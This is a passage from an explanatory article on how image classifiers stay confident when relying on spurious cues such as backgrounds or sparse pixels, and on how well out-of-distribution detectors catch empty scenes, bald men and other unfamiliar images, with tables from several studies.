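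The experiment with isolated textures doesn't depend on the detector, so its result is still valid. It shows that some textures are enough for near-certain predictions, but it doesn't support the researchers' other claim, that confident, accurate predictions *require* the usual texture.

### A few pixels can be enough

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested how confident classifiers remain when nearly all of an image is masked, including both the cue and the object. The method repeatedly masks the pixels that matter least to the predicted label, until only a small set remains that keeps the confidence above a chosen limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels, less than 5% of the pixels was enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% was enough for 90% confidence. People who saw 5%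 of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class only 19.2% of the time.

On ImageNet, the remaining pixels were often near the image borders. For a pizza, they mainly showed the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. These look like ordinary spurious cues, but many other pixel subsets had no meaning a person could recognise.

The confidence is high partly because the search selects pixels that preserve it. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. Other networks also classified the selected subsets poorly. One ResNet-18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 trained the same way reached only 25.8% on them.

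Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets nevertheless contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on such subsets were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole images. This held even when the subsets came from a different type of network. But the new networks may instead have learned to predict the label from the positions of the remaining pixels, because the search selects pixels according to the first network's prediction, for test images as well as training images.

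### Backgrounds without birds

None of these experiments varied how often the cue matched the label in training. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) did this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds were on their usual background, then tested them on photographs of land and water without birds. They also trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA portraits, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men, and tested them on bald men.

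The networks usually gave the label that went with the cue. On average they called 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird", 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", and 86.5% of the bald men grey-haired. The last figure is harder to interpret because bald men tend to be older and may have grey beards, either of which could have led to "grey" without any contribution from gender.

The researchers mainly asked whether a system could detect that these images didn't belong to any of its classes. A detector scores each image and accepts it as familiar if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary test images pass; these are the true positives. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. At a rate of 60%, for example, 600 of 1,000 empty scenes would pass.

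| Training birds on their usual background | Empty land and water scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.89% | 15.32% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 25.53% |
| 90% | 74.39% | 43.89% |

The rate for empty scenes rose by 14.5 points, almost all of it between 50% and 70%. Each figure is an average over four training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points. The rise is about 1.6 times its standard error, so four more runs could give a noticeably different result.

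Two other comparisons suggest that the learned correlation accounts for only part of the problem. When half the birds were on each background, the background carried no information about the label, but the detector still accepted about 60% of the empty scenes. The acceptance rate for photographs of house numbers, which contain neither birds nor landscapes, rose by 28.6 points, twice as much as the rate for empty scenes. A stronger correlation in training seems to make unfamiliar images harder to detect, even when they don't contain the cue.

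### Why the false positive rate isn't confidence

Ming and colleagues based these rates on the energy score, here the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all labels, rather than on softmax probabilities. In the toy classifier, logits of 4 and 2 give a score of 4.1, and logits of 104 and 102 give 104.1, but the confidence is 88.1% in both cases. An empty scene can therefore pass the energy threshold with low confidence or fail it with high confidence. For a detector that uses softmax confidence, they report rates of 74.68% on Waterbirds at the 70% setting and 83.70% for bald men.

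Even with softmax confidence, the rate depends on the ordinary images as much as on the empty ones, because the ordinary images set the threshold. The two-cue model illustrates this. Suppose that every bird contributes +3, the prior is zero, and an empty scene contributes only its background:

| Image | Confidence if 50% of birds were on their usual background | Confidence if 90% were |
|---|---|---|
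| Bird on its usual background | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Bird on the other background | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| Empty scene | 50.0% | 90.0% |

In the left column, a threshold just below 95.3% accepts all the birds and none of the empty scenes. In the right column, at least 5% of the test birds are likely to be on the other background, so the threshold must fall to about 69% to accept enough of them. Every empty scene then passes, and would still pass if the classifier's confidence on it were only 70%. A higher false positive rate can therefore result from higher confidence on empty scenes, lower confidence on birds in the minority groups, or both.

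Ming and colleagues also prove that, with enough of the cue, a classifier that uses it can reach any confidence below 100% without the object. In their model, the log-odds of a label are the prior log-odds plus a fixed weight multiplied by the strength of the cue. If the prior log-odds are zero and each unit of cue adds 2, one unit gives 88.1% confidence and three units give 99.8%. The theorem guarantees only that such inputs exist in the model. Measurements are needed to find out how often real scenes contain that much of the cue.

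### Later tests with the same images

The failure depends on how the network was trained and which score the detector uses. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) repeated the Waterbirds test with CLIP. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a detector based on softmax confidence accepted 39.57% of the unfamiliar images. Without fine-tuning, a detector based on a softmax over CLIP's similarity scores accepted only 5.87%. The researchers attribute the difference to the correlation in the fine-tuning data, although the two scores are also on different scales.

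In a broader comparison, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested eleven existing detectors on ResNet-50s. They confirm the direction of the original result: when the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 90%, most detectors got worse, and those based on the network's outputs suffered more than those based on its internal features. In the settings with the strongest correlations, softmax confidence did badly on all three of these datasets:

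| Unfamiliar images | Accepted by softmax confidence | Accepted by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Bald men | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet cues without the object | 74.1% | 70.4% |

The last row uses the photographs from *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For bald men, the AUC of softmax confidence was 46.0%, so slightly more than half the time, the network was more confident on a randomly chosen photograph of a bald man than on a randomly chosen ordinary portrait. The missing hair therefore did not lower the network's confidence relative to ordinary portraits, and this result doesn't depend on a threshold.

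The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, without using the probabilities. It rejected over 95% of the empty scenes, so the network's features contained enough information to tell that the bird was missing, even though its softmax confidence was too high for a threshold to catch most of these images. For bald men, the detector failed almost as badly as softmax confidence.
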